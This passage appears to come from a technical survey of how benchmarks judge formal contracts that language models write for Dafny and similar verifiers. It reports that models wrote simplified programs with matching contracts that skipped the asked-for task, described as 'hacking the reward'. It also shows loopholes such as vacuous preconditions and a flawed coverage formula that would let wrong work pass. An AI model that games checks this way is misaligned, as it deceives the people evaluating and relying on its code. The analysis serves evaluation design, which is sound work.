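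Finally, a contract that is better than its reference fails an equivalence check. This would happen to a correct contract for the palindrome task, and to the ones in VerusEval that supplied missing guarantees. *SkillForge* has a related problem because, after comparing the contracts, it also requires the generated program to return the same output as the reference program on every admitted input. For array search, a right-to-left scan would fail this test against a left-to-right one, even with identical contracts. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the share of programs judged equivalent was 5 to 7 percentage points below the share that verified. Some of that gap could come from correct programs whose outputs differ from the reference program's.

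### Comparing a contract with its own code

*VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) does without reference specifications because they take a lot of work to write and are often wrong. For each of its 2,389 Dafny problems, a system writes both the code and the contract. The equivalence score requires the code and the contract to match each other.

Ordinary verification checks that the code meets the contract. To check that the contract allows only the code's output, a script takes an arbitrary output that satisfies the contract, calls the method on the same input and uses Dafny to try to prove that the two outputs are equal. Suppose a method returns the larger of a and b, but its postcondition requires only that the result be at least a. For a = 1 and b = 2, the arbitrary output could be 5 while the method returns 2, so the proof fails and the code and contract get no score.

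Dafny verifies a call using only the contract, so the script can succeed only if the contract allows only one output for each input it accepts. In an earlier version of the paper, Zeng, Che and colleagues (2025) state that the output must be the only value that satisfies the specification.

This requirement excludes some good contracts. Zeng and colleagues introduce their method with a binary search whose contract requires the returned index to point to an element equal to the key. For the array [7, 7] and the key 7, both 0 and 1 are valid results. Unless the contract also rules out repeated elements, it should fail the check.

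The check misses the opposite fault, a contract that exactly describes the wrong program. One generated solution was supposed to count the ways to arrange players in a tournament bracket. Its code instead computes 2ⁿ⁻¹ for n players, and its contract requires that same number, so the two match even though both are wrong. The code also passed 85% of the unit tests that a model had written for the task.

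The check also misses preconditions that are too narrow, because the script assumes the contract's own precondition. For example, a search program might always return 0, with a contract whose precondition is that t is the first element and whose postcondition is i = 0. Both proofs succeed, because the code meets the contract and the contract allows only the code's output. They would also succeed with `requires false`.

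| Contract and code | Equivalent to a correct reference | Equivalent to its own code |
|---|---|---|
| `ensures true`, with any code | no | no |
| Exact contract for the wrong task | no | yes |
| Right result, but only on a few of the valid inputs | no | yes |
| Any position of t, with a left-to-right scan | yes | no |

Matching code and contract isn't enough, so Zeng and colleagues also compare the contract with the task. One language model translates the contract back into English, and another judges whether the result agrees with the original description. In the tournament example, the judge gave a score of 5 out of 100. However, the published explanation for that score is about revenues at ski resorts, so it is weak evidence that the judge detected the actual error.

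This additional step is the main check for detecting a wrong task. On the benchmark's newly written problems, GPT-5 had the highest rate of matching code and contract, at only 2.65% with four attempts per problem. Many of these solutions were simplified programs that didn't do what the user had asked, which Zeng and colleagues describe as "hacking the reward". Models can easily learn this shortcut because a simple program is easier to describe exactly than a complicated one.

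A low equivalence score doesn't always mean that a contract is weak. Zeng and colleagues found that only 76% of the programs in one older Dafny collection, 61% in another and 43% in a third passed. One program that failed swaps the first and last elements of an array. They repaired it by adding a postcondition that the array's length stays the same. But array lengths in Dafny can't change, so the clause doesn't exclude any program. The script probably needed the clause because it compares the array with a second, arbitrary one.

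### Choosing between equivalence and one-way strength

If a model writes a contract and a program together, and nobody will use the contract for anything else, verifier acceptance and the soundness direction are enough to guarantee that the program meets the reference. Requiring completeness adds nothing to that guarantee and penalizes a contract that is stronger than the reference.

Completeness matters when other programs have to meet the contract, or when the goal is to measure how well a model understands a specification.

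Requiring equivalence also gives a model little feedback during training. Zeng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write contracts, using a strength reward like *Re:Form*'s. On validation problems, its contracts were stronger than a weak baseline 54% of the time, but almost none earned the equivalence score. An all-or-nothing equivalence reward would have given nearly every attempt zero, leaving training with nothing to reinforce. Their score compares a contract with code, but exact matches with a difficult reference would probably be similarly rare at first.

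The quality of the references matters just as much, since a model trained with an equivalence reward also learns to reproduce their omissions. If the references have been carefully checked, a sensible compromise is to give most of the reward only when a specification passes both acceptance and soundness, and to add a smaller bonus for completeness. The bonus would discourage arbitrary extra requirements, but a contract stronger than the reference could still earn most of the reward. None of these studies tests such a reward, so its effect on training is unknown.

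*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) evaluates contracts by one-way strength. Its benchmark, VeriCodeBench, has 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python. For each problem, the model writes a contract and then has to write code that verifies against it. The evaluator breaks the reference into separate requirements and counts the problem as solved only if the generated contract covers all of them and the code verifies. A contract that demands the first position of t could therefore pass when the reference allows any position.

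For postconditions, some combination of the generated clauses must imply each reference clause. For preconditions the implication is reversed, which should deny credit for excluding valid inputs. However, the published formula requires a reference precondition to imply only *some* of the generated preconditions. Suppose the reference requires t to occur in the array, and the generated contract has two preconditions, "the array is non-empty" and "false". The reference precondition implies the first, so it counts as covered. If the generated contract also copied the reference postcondition, any program would verify and the problem would count as solved. To close this gap, the evaluator would have to check that the reference implies all the generated preconditions together, as Pr ⇒ Pg does.

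The choice of rule can also change how systems rank. In the first run of the CLEVER audit, GPT-5.4 had 49 accepted contracts and Kimi had 34. If the mismatches classified as stronger had counted as passes, GPT-5.4 would have had 53 and Kimi 56. These classifications are judgements, not proofs, and the calculation leaves out correct contracts that were stronger than a faulty reference. Still, a benchmark that reports only equivalence partly measures whether a model's habits resemble those of the people who wrote the references.

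An evaluation should report the two directions of equivalence separately, along with the number of cases it couldn't decide. *Beyond Type-checking* records a comparison as inconclusive if its search doesn't find a proof in both directions. It also scores preconditions separately. The researchers built a contract that passed every test of its postcondition but admitted none of the required inputs.
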